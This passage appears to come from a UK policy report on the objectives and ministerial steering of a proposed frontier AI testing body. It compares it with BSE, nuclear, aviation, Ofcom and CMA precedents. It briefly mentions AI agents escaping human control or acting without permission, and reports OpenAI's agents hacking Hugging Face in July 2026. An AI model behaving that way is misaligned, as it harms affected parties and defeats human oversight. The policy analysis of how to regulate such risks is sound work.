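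Ministers did refuse to extend the growth objective to clearing houses. These firms stand between buyers and sellers and bear the loss if one of them fails to pay, so the collapse of a clearing house could damage the whole financial system. An amendment would have given the Bank of England a secondary objective on competitiveness and growth when it supervises them. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that clearing houses manage risk at the centre of global markets and that their value depends on reliability. The Bank has only a narrower secondary objective to facilitate innovation in clearing services.

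The same reasoning seems to apply to frontier AI, where one failure could affect many countries and companies at once. A government that considers a growth objective unsuitable for clearing houses would need to explain why it was suitable for the body that tests whether models can help with biological weapons.

### The Information Commissioner's longer list

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the Information Commissioner a principal objective with two parts. The Commissioner must secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and promote public trust in the way organisations use it. The Commissioner must also have regard to several other matters where they seem relevant:

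- the desirability of promoting innovation;
- the desirability of promoting competition;
- the importance of preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime;
- the need to safeguard public and national security;
- the fact that children may be less aware of the risks of data processing.

Innovation and competition rank below protection. The Commissioner need only have regard to them, so they have less formal legal force than the financial regulators' growth objective. The Commissioner is also subject to the separate growth duty in the Deregulation Act.

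But even under the principal objective, the Commissioner has to decide what level of protection is "appropriate" with regard to the interests of the organisations that use personal data, as well as those of the people the data describes. A company can therefore argue about cost under that objective, without relying on the lower duty on innovation. If an AI body had to secure "an appropriate level of safety, having regard to the interests of developers", ranking innovation below safety would give the public little extra protection.

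The Act is too recent to provide good evidence of results. The Commissioner's position is also unusual because many people enforce their data rights themselves, by complaining to a company or suing it. People can't do this about a pathogen that a model might help someone make in the future.

### Food safety after BSE

BSE, a fatal brain disease, spread through British cattle from the mid-1980s. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food looked after farmers' interests and shared responsibility for food safety with the health department. For years ministers and officials told the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease in people, which has killed 178 people in Britain.

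Philip James, a nutrition scientist, proposed an independent food agency in a 1997 report for Tony Blair. James thought the public had lost confidence partly because the agriculture ministry had to serve both producers and consumers. The Food Standards Act 1999 created the Food Standards Agency, whose main objective is to protect public health from risks connected with food and to protect consumers' other interests in relation to food. The agency has no duty to promote the food industry and answers to Parliament through health ministers.

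The inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000, six months after the agency opened. It was less critical of the ministry than many people expected. Phillips found that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers at the expense of consumers, and that the government had not lied about BSE. Ministers had believed that the risk to people was remote and had reassured the public too much because they feared causing panic. The inquiry also criticised slow decisions, weak enforcement in slaughterhouses and poor coordination between departments. The epidemic came from feeding cattle the remains of other cattle.

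One finding does point to the double role. In the first half of 1987, officials restricted information about the new disease, partly because they feared damage to exports. Restricting information was enough to cause harm, because vets and scientists outside the government's own service learned about the disease later than they might have.

Section 23 of the Food Standards Agency's Act requires it to consider the size of a risk, including how uncertain the evidence is, and the likely costs and benefits of using or not using a power. In 2003 it advised ministers to end the ban on eating meat from cattle more than 30 months old and to test those animals for BSE instead, because the risk had fallen and the ban had become disproportionate. The government made the change in 2005. The agency recommended relaxing a safety rule that was expensive for farmers, even though its main objective was public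 health and it had no duty to help them.

Separation also caused problems. In 2010 the government moved responsibility for nutrition and much of food labelling in England away from the agency. After shops were found to have sold horsemeat as beef in 2013, the National Audit Office reported that people in the food industry and local councils were confused about who was responsible for what. An AI body that shared its subject with Ofcom, the Information Commissioner and the security agencies could easily cause the same confusion.

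### The US Atomic Energy Commission

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage a private nuclear power industry and also license its reactors. By the early 1970s, critics believed the commission had put promotion ahead of safety. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the commission's own experts questioned whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work, and researchers complained of pressure to keep such doubts quiet.

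The commission's handling of its reactor accident study is the closest precedent for AI testing. In 1957 it published an estimate that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. In 1964 and 1965 researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory updated the estimate for the much larger reactors companies were planning, and found the worst case might kill up to 45,000. The commission did not publish the update, and the papers became public only in 1973, after a request under the Freedom of Information Act.

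The commission had a respectable argument, because the researchers had estimated the damage from an extreme accident without a reliable figure for its likelihood. Officials feared that the public would misunderstand the result. AISI could face the same difficulty if it found that a model could in theory help cause a catastrophe but did not know how likely that was. A body that also had to promote AI would have an extra reason to wait for better evidence, which might take years.

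In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Complaints about the old commission's double role as regulator and promoter mattered, but President Nixon also wanted a single agency for energy research after the oil embargo of 1973. The change was not prompted by an official inquiry into a nuclear disaster.

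The old habits continued under the new arrangement. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the regulatory side of its predecessor and brought their working methods with them. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission of inquiry, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that some of the promotional philosophy had survived inside the NRC, which had sometimes "erred on the side of the industry's convenience". Kemeny's commission also blamed poor operator training, a confusing control room and the failure to learn from an earlier incident at another plant.

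AISI's staff would probably move to a new statutory body in much the same way. They would bring their expertise and their habit of relying on developers' cooperation. If Parliament wanted the body to challenge developers more often, a new objective might take years to have that effect unless the body also recruited people with enforcement experience.

### Aviation and the promotion clause

The 1958 Act that founded the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also required it both to promote civil aviation and to regulate its safety. On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Five months later Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority and removed "promoting" from the relevant duty, though the FAA still had to consider "encouraging and developing" civil aviation.

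The members of Congress who settled the final text did not expect it to change how the FAA worked. They said they wanted to address a public perception that promoting the industry might conflict with safety. That is a modest aim for a law, but a reasonable one if people no longer believe a regulator's reassurances.

In August 1997, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, concluded that oxygen generators in the cargo hold had started the fire. A maintenance contractor had packed them improperly, ValuJet had not supervised the contractor, and the FAA had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold. The board had recommended such equipment in 1988, after an earlier fire, but the FAA had declined to require it because the estimated cost exceeded the estimated benefit.

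The board did not attribute that decision to the duty to promote aviation. A regulator concerned only with safety might have reached the same conclusion if it had used the same cost-benefit analysis. The difficulty was in valuing the prevention of a very rare accident, which is also a problem with frontier AI. Requiring an AI body to weigh costs and benefits is sensible, but the Act should also require it to consider uncertainty, as the Food Standards Act does.

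The 1996 change also did little to reduce the FAA's dependence on manufacturers. Safety had been the FAA's highest priority in law for more than twenty years when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2020, after an investigation, a House of Representatives committee blamed Boeing for faulty assumptions about a flight control system, commercial pressure and concealment of information, and criticised the FAA's oversight. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

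### Can a body that only protects be too careful?

Kingman and Vadera, a former Treasury official and a former minister, think the British system already favours caution. They report that the number of UK regulators has grown by more than 30% since 2000, and calculate that the number of words in force in Acts of Parliament rose by about 80% between 2000 and 2020, to 52.5 million. Both figures fit their argument, though word counts are a crude measure of regulatory burden because a long Act may contain useful exemptions.

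The think tank Policy Exchange argued in *Re-engineering Regulation* (2022) that fear of blame pushes regulators and the firms they regulate towards red tape. American experience gives the argument some support. In 2024 Congress, worried about slow nuclear licensing, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. This restored a little of the promotional role that Congress had taken away from the nuclear regulator fifty years earlier.

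An overly cautious AI body could also do harm. A model that helps people make pathogens may also help scientists design vaccines, and better cyber defences may depend on the same abilities as attacks. If the body delayed such a model for a year to remove a small risk, the delay might harm more people than the release would have.

That is a good reason to make the body consider benefits, but a weaker reason to make it promote an industry. Patients benefit from a vaccine, while a competitiveness objective directs attention to the companies that sell the model. An Act could require the body to consider how allowing a model would benefit the public, including any benefits for safety, without mentioning the success of British AI firms.

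Kingman and Vadera want the government to measure the substantive costs of regulation as well as the paperwork costs, and to keep the total at or below its July 2024 level. A new Better Regulation Executive at the centre of government, with an external chair, would challenge proposals early and regularly question the main regulators about their performance. A review would give regulators simpler duties, fewer functions and fewer staff, but more freedom to hire specialists. Major new measures would be reviewed within five years. The remedies that Kingman and Vadera put first do not include a growth objective for every regulator.

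They would also set up a statutory UK Innovation Office to help new products reach the market, with power to run sandboxes in every sector. The Office, rather than the safety regulator, would then do much of the work of promoting new products. The two would still disagree, but each could argue its case openly, and ministers would have to settle the dispute in view of Parliament. The risk for an AI body is that the Innovation Office, with powers across all sectors, would usually have stronger backing in government.

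Two of the paper's examples of good regulation, Open Banking and the FCA's sandbox for new financial firms, also suggest that a regulator can encourage innovation without a growth objective. Both began years before the 2023 objective and drew on duties to promote competition. Open Banking, which made the largest banks share account data with other providers at a customer's request, had about 17 million users in April 2026. The Lords committee still found too much caution at the FCA and the PRA almost two years after they acquired the growth objective, so the objective had not quickly solved the problem.

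### What applies to a body that tests models

The evidence from finance mostly concerns permissions. Firms want quicker approvals, and a secondary growth objective may push officials to give them. An institute that tests models with the developer's consent grants no permission, so a growth objective would have little to speed up. The institute could still agree a timetable for each test and publish how often it finished on time. If Parliament later made release depend on a test, a statutory deadline would be more useful than a general aim of growth, provided that a missed deadline did not automatically allow release.

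The failures over information apply much more directly to a testing institute. Officials restricted news of BSE in 1987 and the Atomic Energy Commission withheld the Brookhaven update, and neither needed a licensing power to do so. A testing institute produces little except findings, so a conflict of interest would damage its most important work. Giving it no duty to promote AI, even as a secondary objective, is therefore better than relying on a careful ranking of its objectives.

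A related danger is that such a body reassures the public too much. In the BSE case, officials sincerely believed that the risk was small, but they sounded more certain than the science allowed. AISI's founding paper avoided this mistake by ruling out calling any system "safe". A body with an objective to increase the use of AI, or even public trust in it, would find it harder to keep to that position. Developers about to launch a product would be eager for an official statement that it was safe.

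The choice of sponsor department may matter as much as the objective. If the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade sponsored the body, one Cabinet minister would be responsible both for the AI industry's success and for the organisation that tests its products. The old agriculture ministry was in a similar position. Parliament could give the body a sound safety objective and still leave its budget with a minister who had promised investors rapid growth. The Food Standards Agency both has a protective objective and reports to Parliament through ministers who do not represent farmers.

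The 737 MAX case shows the danger of a regulator depending on the companies it oversees, and no statutory objective can remove that dependence. Boeing knew far more about its aircraft than the FAA did, just as AI developers know far more about their models than AISI does. It would help to give the body a legal right to information, enough specialists to check companies' claims, and rules on when staff can move between it and the companies it tests.

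Ministers might also ask the body to promote AI assurance firms, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to support. Publishing test methods that any of these firms can use would do little harm. But a target for growing the assurance industry would give the body a reason to overlook firms' poor work, and the public might then rely on certificates that meant very little.

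## How does the statement of strategic priorities for Ofcom work?

Parliament sets Ofcom's objectives, but ministers can influence how Ofcom applies them by publishing a statement of strategic priorities. Ofcom must have regard to the statement but need not follow it. Ministers must first consult on a draft and give both Houses of Parliament a chance to reject it. Once the statement is published, Ofcom must explain what it will do in response.

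The statements have had little visible effect so far. No published Ofcom decision clearly results from the 2025 online safety statement, and Ofcom's reply to ministers largely described existing work. The procedure would still suit a frontier AI body better than private requests from ministers, because everyone can see what the government has asked for. But Parliament would need to change parts of the procedure, above all the rule that normally fixes a statement for five years.

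### Two powers and one procedure

The older power to set Ofcom's strategic priorities covers telecoms, the radio spectrum and post. The Digital Economy Act 2017 added it to the Communications Act 2003 as sections 2A to 2C, and ministers used it in 2019 and 2026. The newer power, in sections 172 and 173 of the Online Safety Act 2023, covers online safety. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, was the first to use it.

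The steps are the same under both Acts. A secretary of state drafts the statement and consults Ofcom, and anyone else the minister thinks appropriate, for at least 40 days. The minister then makes any changes the responses seem to require and lays the draft before Parliament. If neither House votes against it within another 40 days, the minister may "designate" the statement, which brings it into force.

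| Step | Online safety | Telecoms, spectrum and post |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation opened | 20 November 2024 | 21 July 2025 |
| Consultation closed | 10 January 2025 | 18 September 2025 |
| Minister laid the draft before Parliament | 8 May 2025 | 11 February 2026 |
| Minister designated the statement | 2 July 2025 | 27 April 2026 |
| Ofcom replied | 25 July 2025 | 4 June 2026 |

The online safety statement took about seven and a half months from first draft to designation, and the telecoms statement took just over nine. In theory a minister could finish in about three months, but officials need time to read the responses. The parliamentary period also pauses during any recess of more than four days, which is why 55 days passed between 8 May and 2 July 2025.

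Kyle's department invited 38 organisations of its choosing to comment on the draft online safety priorities and received 21 responses (DSIT, *Explanatory Memorandum to the Statement of Strategic Priorities for Online Safety*, 2025). Officials kept all five priorities but added detail. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove online images of child sexual abuse, was pleased that the government had adopted some of its suggestions (IWF, 2025). The telecoms consultation was open to the public and received more than 70 responses (DSIT, *Explanatory Memorandum to the Statement of Strategic Priorities for telecommunications*, 2026).

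### What Kyle asked for

The UK government's *Draft Statement of Strategic Priorities for Online Safety* (2025) has five priorities:

- safety by design, meaning that companies should build protection into their services from the start, especially for children and for women and girls;
- transparency and accountability, so that users and researchers can find out what harm occurs on a platform and what the company does about it;
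- agile regulation, to keep up with new harms such as AI-generated content;
- an inclusive and resilient society, in which people can recognise false information;
- innovation in safety technology, both to protect users and to "drive growth".

These five headings contain 20 narrower aims, many of them still broad. A few requests are specific enough for an outsider to check. For example, the government asks Ofcom to meet DSIT every April to discuss whether changes in AI call for a new version of Ofcom's AI strategy. It also expects Ofcom to take action against small but dangerous services, such as forums that encourage suicide, if they break the rules, but not to impose burdensome requirements on very low-risk services.

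The priorities have to relate to Ofcom's existing online safety functions, so Kyle could not use the statement to give Ofcom new ones. DSIT says the statement informs how Ofcom uses its discretion but does not change its legal powers or obligations. The government promised to consider legislation if Ofcom lacked the power to contribute to a priority.

The minister also cannot amend or replace a statement within five years of designating it unless there is a general election, government policy on the subject changes significantly, or the minister judges that the statement conflicts with Ofcom's general duties. Ofcom cannot suspend a statement because of such a conflict, but it would still have to carry out its duties, since it need only have regard to the priorities.

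### What Ofcom did in response

Ofcom had 40 days after designation, or longer if the minister agreed, to explain what it proposed to do. It replied in 23 days. Its letter confirmed that it was aligned with the government's priorities and identified subjects that needed more discussion, including the risks from emerging technologies, according to MLex's *UK online platforms get Ofcom's response to government safety priorities* (2025).

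In its *Response to Ofcom Plan of Work 2026/7*, the Online Safety Act Network, which works with more than 70 campaign groups and academics, called Ofcom's reply "a fairly thin collation" of things the regulator was already doing. Under safety by design, for example, Ofcom had offered a recently formed network for research on children and promised to build its ability to use data. The Online Safety Act Network found no new commitments on transparency.

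They also searched Ofcom's draft plan for 2026–27, published about six months after the statement took effect. The draft did not contain the phrase "safety by design", the minister's first priority, but mentioned growth 17 times. Ofcom's leaders told them at a meeting in January 2026 that the statement informed everything Ofcom did and that the plan was not meant to cover everything. Griffiths (2026), in *Making life safer online*, later made a similar point on Ofcom's behalf, writing that a short plan for the whole organisation inevitably leaves out many of the considerations behind it. That is a reasonable defence of a short document, but it makes the statement's influence very hard to test.

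Ofcom must also publish a review every 12 months of what it has done in consequence of the statement. The first appeared in July 2026, spread through the online safety chapter of Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026). It had been a busy year, with investigations into nearly 100 online services. Ofcom matched much of this activity to the government's priorities with phrases such as "in line with", "consistent with" and "relates to". None of these phrases means that Ofcom acted because of the statement, and in several cases it could not have done:

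- Ofcom linked age checks on pornography sites to the statement, but the Online Safety Act already required them.
- Ofcom set up a taskforce on small but risky services. The government had noted in the statement itself that Ofcom had already explained how it would tackle them.
- Ofcom opened its investigation into an online suicide forum in April 2025, nearly three months before Kyle designated the statement.
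- Ofcom's new data and intelligence team is the most plausible candidate, but Ofcom was already building that capability when it replied to Kyle in July 2025.

Ofcom did not say in the chapter whether the April meeting on AI had happened, although the request for that meeting was one of the easiest to report on.

The statement may still have influenced Ofcom, which saw the draft in November 2024 and may have adjusted its plans before anything became binding. Ministers may equally have chosen priorities they knew Ofcom shared. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because Ofcom has not said what it would have done without the statement.

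The reply to the telecoms statement was similar. Dawes (2026), Ofcom's chief executive, cited a broadband review that Ofcom had finished in March and a spectrum auction from the previous October, both before the statement was designated. Dawes also promised to set out plans by the end of 2026 for better reporting of mobile coverage on roads and railways. Ministers had asked for better coverage reporting, so the statement may have contributed to this promise, though Ofcom was already improving its coverage data.

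### Is the process too vague, too political or too weakly controlled?

The statement's vagueness is partly deliberate. A minister who specified which companies to investigate, or how many, would be making the regulator's decisions. General wording also stays relevant for longer, since "emerging harms" will cover products not yet invented. But it also lets Ofcom fit almost any project under one of the 20 aims. The Online Safety Act Network had expected more from the statement, and early in 2025 it read the draft as a framework for reprioritising Ofcom's work for the rest of the Parliament (Online Safety Act Network).

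5Rights, a children's charity, welcomed the final priorities but also wanted stronger regulation (5Rights' *UK Government sets unambiguous direction for a safer online world*). It objected more to the limits of the existing rules, which a statement of priorities cannot change, than to Kyle's wording.

Ministers can use a statement to promote an aim that Parliament ranked lower, as the telecoms statement shows. Ofcom's principal duty is to further the interests of citizens and consumers, yet all five of the statement's headings refer to growth. Comms Council UK, a telecoms trade body, read the draft as framing economic growth as "the primary objective for regulation" (Comms Council UK's *Government publishes draft strategic priorities for Ofcom on telecoms, spectrum and post* (2026)). Dawes replied that Ofcom would support the government's priorities while continuing to put its primary duty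 first. A regulator can give this answer if its Act sets a clear main duty, but it would be much harder if the Act listed duties without ranking them.

In other respects the statement is a fairly mild form of political pressure. It is public, it takes months to produce, and the regulator may depart from it. Ministers who want something quickly tend to use other means. Kendall (2025) wrote to Ofcom less than four months after her predecessor had designated the online safety statement. In her letter, *Implementation and enforcement of the Online Safety Act*, she insisted that Ofcom implement the whole Act as quickly as possible. She did not need to consult anyone or lay the letter before Parliament. In July 2026, after a meeting with three ministers, Ofcom's new chair, Cheshire (2026), wrote to tell them that Ofcom was already reviewing its structure, pace and priorities for online safety,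 but did not mention the statement.

Parliament's control is weak. A statement takes effect without a debate or vote if both Houses do nothing, and neither House can amend the draft. The 40 days for the telecoms statement ended on 17 April 2026 without a blocking resolution, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Economy* (2026). DSIT wrote "None" under the heading for matters of special interest to Parliament in both explanatory memoranda.

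The government justifies this light treatment on the grounds that a statement does not impose anything on businesses. DSIT did not prepare a full impact assessment for either statement because, it said, any resulting regulatory decisions would be for Ofcom to make. That is legally correct. But regulators also need only have regard to the general guidance on the growth duty, and that guidance requires the approval of both Houses. It is hard to see why a document written to change one regulator's priorities should need less parliamentary approval.

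### How the mechanism would fit a frontier AI body

AISI has no such statement, because ministers can tell its staff what to work on. If Parliament made the body independent, ministers would still have a legitimate interest in whether it spent the next year on biological weapons or on AI agents that escape human control. A public statement would be a sensible way to express that interest. Nobody has tried the Ofcom model on an organisation that tests AI, so we can only infer how well each part would transfer.

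The priorities ministers set for Ofcom must relate to its functions. That limit would be too loose for an AI body, because a function such as "testing advanced AI" could serve almost any purpose. Under that limit, a minister could ask the body to concentrate on tests that help British companies sell their products. The Act should therefore require every priority to further the body's statutory objective. If that objective were to protect the public from serious harm, ministers could not use a statement to add economic growth as an aim if Parliament had left it out.

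A statement of strategic priorities cannot create powers for Ofcom, and one advantage of this limit should carry over to an AI body. A minister who wanted the body to test every frontier model before release would have to give it a legal right of access.

A duty to have regard to ministers' priorities seems about right for decisions on what the AI body studies, because it could not test for everything and an elected government can reasonably have views on what should come first. But Ofcom must have regard to the government's statements of strategic priorities whenever it exercises the functions they cover. If Parliament copied that wording, the duty could also apply to how the AI body interpreted a test and when it published the result. The Act creating the duty should exclude both. It should also prevent ministers from naming a particular model or developer in a statement, since a minister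 could otherwise ask the body to prioritise one company's launch.

Both Ofcom powers belong to "the Secretary of State", which in British law means any secretary of state. In practice, the sponsor department drafts the statement. If that were the new business and science department, the officials responsible for attracting AI investment would also write the AI testing body's priorities. Parliament could require the home secretary, or whichever minister answers for AI security, to agree the text.

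A forty-day consultation gives a developer with a policy team enough time to respond, but it may be too short for a university laboratory or a small charity. The invitation-only consultation on online safety would be a poor model because a minister could choose mostly sympathetic respondents. An open consultation would be fairer if the government published the responses.

Some of the body's priorities would depend on intelligence that ministers could not publish. If GCHQ learned that a hostile state was using a type of model to attack power stations, consulting publicly on that priority would reveal what GCHQ knew. Ministers could keep the public statement general and send the body a confidential threat assessment, as the government already does in nuclear security. The assessment should describe the threat and leave the choice of tests to the body, because otherwise it could replace the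 public statement in setting the body's priorities.

Both Houses should have to approve the AI body's first statement, because it would settle much that the Act had left open. For urgent changes, Parliament sometimes allows ministers to make regulations that take effect at once but lapse unless both Houses approve them within a few weeks. This procedure would let a minister respond to a serious incident without waiting seven months, and MPs would still get a vote.

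Ofcom's experience suggests that a regulator can too easily satisfy a duty to explain "what it proposes to do" by listing its current projects. An AI body should have to divide its reply into work it was already doing, work it would start because of the statement, and work it would stop or delay to make room. It should also identify any priority it did not intend to pursue and give reasons. The annual review could use the same headings, so that a select committee could see whether ministers had changed the body's work. This would add only modest paperwork. The body could leave out details that would help an attacker.

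### Would a five-year lock make sense for AI?

A lock on Ofcom's priorities is useful in telecoms because companies lay fibre networks that take years to pay for themselves. Ofcom has a ten-year regulatory plan to give them confidence, but investors might reasonably delay if ministers could rewrite its priorities every few months. Testing priorities for AI don't support such long investments, and AI changes far more quickly than telecoms. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, as in AISI's tests, it would almost triple in the time it took to produce the online safety statement and grow about 4,000-fold over five years. The trend may well not last that long, but it would still be unreasonable to expect testing priorities chosen in 2027 to suit 2032.

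The restriction on early amendments is weaker than it sounds, because the government decides its own policy. A minister who wants to amend a statement early can often justify it by changing policy first. In June 2026 Kendall announced a ban on social media companies offering their services to children (Kendall (2026), in *June progress statement*). This came less than a year after Kyle had designated the online safety statement, and was probably a big enough change to let ministers amend it.

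The lock would therefore give an AI body little protection when it most needed it. A minister who disliked its work on loss of control could announce a new AI strategy and then issue a new statement that left the subject out. A minister acting in good faith might hesitate to issue a new statement, because none of the three exceptions mentions a change in technology or a serious incident. Government policy did not change on the day OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so lawyers could have argued about whether a significant change in policy had occurred by the time ministers wanted to act.

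The history of the telecoms statement suggests that neglect is the more common problem. The 2019 version stayed in force for more than six years, and DSIT eventually called it "outdated". techUK's *DSIT publishes Statement of Strategic Priorities for telecoms and spectrum* (2026) describes the replacement as "long-awaited". The lock did not cause the delay, because a general election in December 2019, weeks after the minister designated the statement, allowed ministers to replace it. Neither Ofcom Act requires a minister to review a statement after any length of time.

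For AI, an expiry date would be more useful than a five-year restriction on amendments. A statement could lapse after three years unless Parliament approved a new one, with no more than one amendment a year in the meantime. This would limit interference and stop outdated priorities from shaping the body's work. An earlier amendment could be allowed if the body advised, in a published letter, that the risks had changed substantially, so that the exception would depend on a technical judgement rather than a change in the government's plans.

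A shorter cycle would take up more of officials' time and give developers more frequent opportunities to lobby. If each statement took nine months to prepare, officials would spend a quarter of a three-year term writing the next one. The body could reduce the need to amend the statement by keeping detailed choices in its own work plan, which it could change within days. For example, ministers might make AI agents acting without permission a priority for three years, and the body would decide each month which models to test and how.

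## How else do ministers steer independent bodies without giving orders?

Ministers can influence an independent regulator without a statutory statement of priorities, by writing letters, replacing chairs, setting budgets and agreeing goals for the year. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they used several of these methods on the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers and protects consumers. The CMA became friendlier to mergers, although it had begun some of the changes before ministers wrote to it.

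Ministers would probably treat a frontier AI body similarly. Its founding Act could make much of the pressure public and make the chair and the budget harder to threaten, but it could not stop a minister from pressing the chair privately by phone.

### Five months at the CMA

At an investment summit on 14 October 2024, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to get rid of regulation that needlessly held back investment. The law firm Slaughter and May called the speech a "warning shot".

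On 24 December 2024 Starmer, the chancellor and the business secretary wrote to 17 regulators. In the copy sent to the Civil Aviation Authority, they asked for five measurable commitments that would help growth "within a tolerable level of risk", and they wanted answers by 16 January (10 Downing Street, *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth*, 2024). They said they respected regulators' independence, and they cited no legal power.

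Some regulators were keener than others. Bates Wells noticed that Ofcom tended to stress consumer protection, while the Environment Agency pointed out that it would need new legislation to work differently. The FCA was enthusiastic but wanted ministers to accept greater risk-taking in return. In the FCA's *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2025), its chief executive told them this was "crucial".

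The CMA's chair and chief executive, Bokkerink and Cardell (2025), replied on 13 January in *Response to correspondence from government*. They offered five actions, including a drive against companies that rig bids for public contracts. All five came from a draft annual plan the CMA published the same day.

Bokkerink left eight days later. The UK government's *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025) said the business secretary had "accepted the resignation", but the BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair* reported that ministers had forced him out because the CMA had not convinced them it was focused enough on growth. Government sources told the BBC they wanted to send a signal while the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was courting investors in Davos. Reeves said the next day that Bokkerink had a "different strategic approach", according to Alliance News' *UK CMA boss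 stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025). Because he resigned, ministers never had to state a formal ground for removing him.

His replacement, first as interim chair and from February 2026 for a five-year term, was Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business.

Ministers issued the strategic steer last, publishing a draft on 13 February 2025 and the final text, the UK government's *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025), on 15 May. They asked the CMA to give appropriate consideration to "prioritising pro-growth and pro-investment interventions" where it could choose which cases to open or was considering remedies. They also accepted that it must exercise its statutory functions independently. The UK government's *Draft strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025) had introduced the CMA without the word "independent",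 which ministers added after consultation.

Governments have issued strategic steers to the CMA since it opened in 2014. Greenberg Traurig's *UK Government's 2025 Strategic Priorities for the CMA* describes them as non-binding, and Freshfields' *The UK Government's Strategic Steer to the CMA* explains that ministers, by settled practice, stay out of specific cases.

### How much did the steer cause?

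Ministers influenced less than the order of events suggests, because Cardell had already announced or promised much of what they asked for. The last column of the table is an inference from the dates.

| Change at the CMA | When it began | Most likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| A more open procedure for in-depth ("phase 2") merger reviews | Coming into effect by November 2024 | The CMA |
| A review of merger remedies, the conditions on which it lets a deal through | Announced on 21 November 2024 | The CMA, perhaps prompted by Starmer's October speech |
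| Faster targets for the early stages of a review | Announced on 13 February 2025, hours before the draft steer | The CMA's earlier plans, probably sped up by ministers |
| Leaving more global deals to foreign authorities | Under study in February 2025, then in the May steer | Impossible to separate |
| Yearly reporting on growth and on feedback from business | Promised in November 2024 | The CMA; ministers then made it a requirement |

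Cardell (2024) made the November announcements in *Driving growth*, a speech at Chatham House. She said that businesses worried about the pace, predictability, proportionality and process of merger control. These became the "4Ps", the CMA's label for its whole reform programme. She also defended the CMA's record, saying that in the previous year it had opened 54 initial investigations, sent nine to an in-depth review and prohibited one deal. Linklaters' *Pro-growth merger control* nevertheless called the speech the clearest public signal so far of a new tone on mergers.

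The new targets were more concrete. Cardell (2025), in *New CMA proposals to drive growth, investment and business confidence*, promised to cut the talks before a formal review from an average of 65 working days to 40, and the target for simple initial reviews from 35 working days to 25. She wrote the article 23 days after her chair had lost his job, and she described the draft steer in it, so she knew the steer's contents before the public did. The steer may have mattered little by then, because the CMA already knew what ministers wanted from a speech, a letter and the chair's dismissal.

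It is hard to say whether the CMA also became more lenient in its decisions. Gurr told MPs that it had blocked one merger in 2024, none in 2025 and one in January 2026, and he was right that such small numbers prove little. Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope* gives a better indicator, which is that the CMA was opening fewer initial investigations in the financial year 2025–26 than in any other year of the current merger regime. Higher thresholds partly explain this, however. The CMA had recently doubled the market size below which it may leave a merger alone, to £30 million, and Parliament had raised some of the legal thresholds for review from January 2025.

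The steer probably had more influence on the CMA's longer-term plans. Gurr said its new strategy, which runs to 2029, clearly reflected the steer. A later chief executive who wanted to return to tougher merger control would have to explain why the CMA was departing from a published government document.

In January 2026 ministers proposed a change to the CMA that would make their influence over its chair matter more. An independent expert panel now decides in-depth merger cases, so a new chair can't simply change the result of one. The government would replace the panel with a sub-committee of the board, partly because critics dislike the chief executive having to answer to Parliament for decisions she had no part in, according to Mills & Reeve. John Vickers, who once ran the CMA's predecessor, thinks the plan would increase the risk of political interference, or at least the perception of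 it (Menon (2026), in *UK govt plans for CMA would remove checks against meddling*). To avoid the same risk, the chair of an AI body should have no part in deciding what a test found.

### The Treasury's letters

In finance, some ministerial letters have a legal basis. Part 1A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires the Treasury to make recommendations to the FCA at least once in each Parliament. These "remit letters" set out aspects of the government's economic policy, and the FCA must have regard to them. The Bank of England Act 1998 provides for similar letters to the committee that runs the PRA.

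Until 2023, neither regulator had to reply to ministers' recommendations. Parliament then passed a clause requiring replies, which a minister explained in committee (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 33*). Each regulator must now reply within 12 months, and yearly after that, saying what it has done or why it has not acted. It can therefore lawfully decline a recommendation if it gives reasons. The FCA's latest reply, *Recommendations for the Financial Conduct Authority (section 1JA FSMA)* (2026), is polite but firm about the order of its duties. In it, the chief executive told the chancellor that advancing the FCA's statutory objectives was its "main contribution" to economic policy.

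The Treasury also writes at least once a year to two other committees of the Bank of England. The Financial Policy Committee, which looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole, receives recommendations and must either act on them or explain why not. The letter to the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, has much more force because it defines the price stability that the committee must pursue. For many years the Treasury has defined it as inflation of 2%. If Parliament copied this second arrangement for AI, a minister could redefine "serious harm" every year by letter. It would be safer to put that definition in regulations that both Houses had to approve.

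Ministers send informal letters as well as statutory ones. Reeves sent the FCA a remit letter in November 2024, and the FCA still received the Christmas Eve letter six weeks later. It had a year by law to answer the remit letter, but it answered the Christmas Eve letter in 23 days. No statute required the PRA to report back, but its chief executive wrote to the same three offices in December 2025 about the five changes he had promised a year before (Woods, 2025).

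### Goals for 2026/27

The government has since turned its request for commitments into annual targets. Its *Growth Goals 26/27* covers 16 regulators. Departments drew up the goals and meant them to be measurable, though they vary a good deal.

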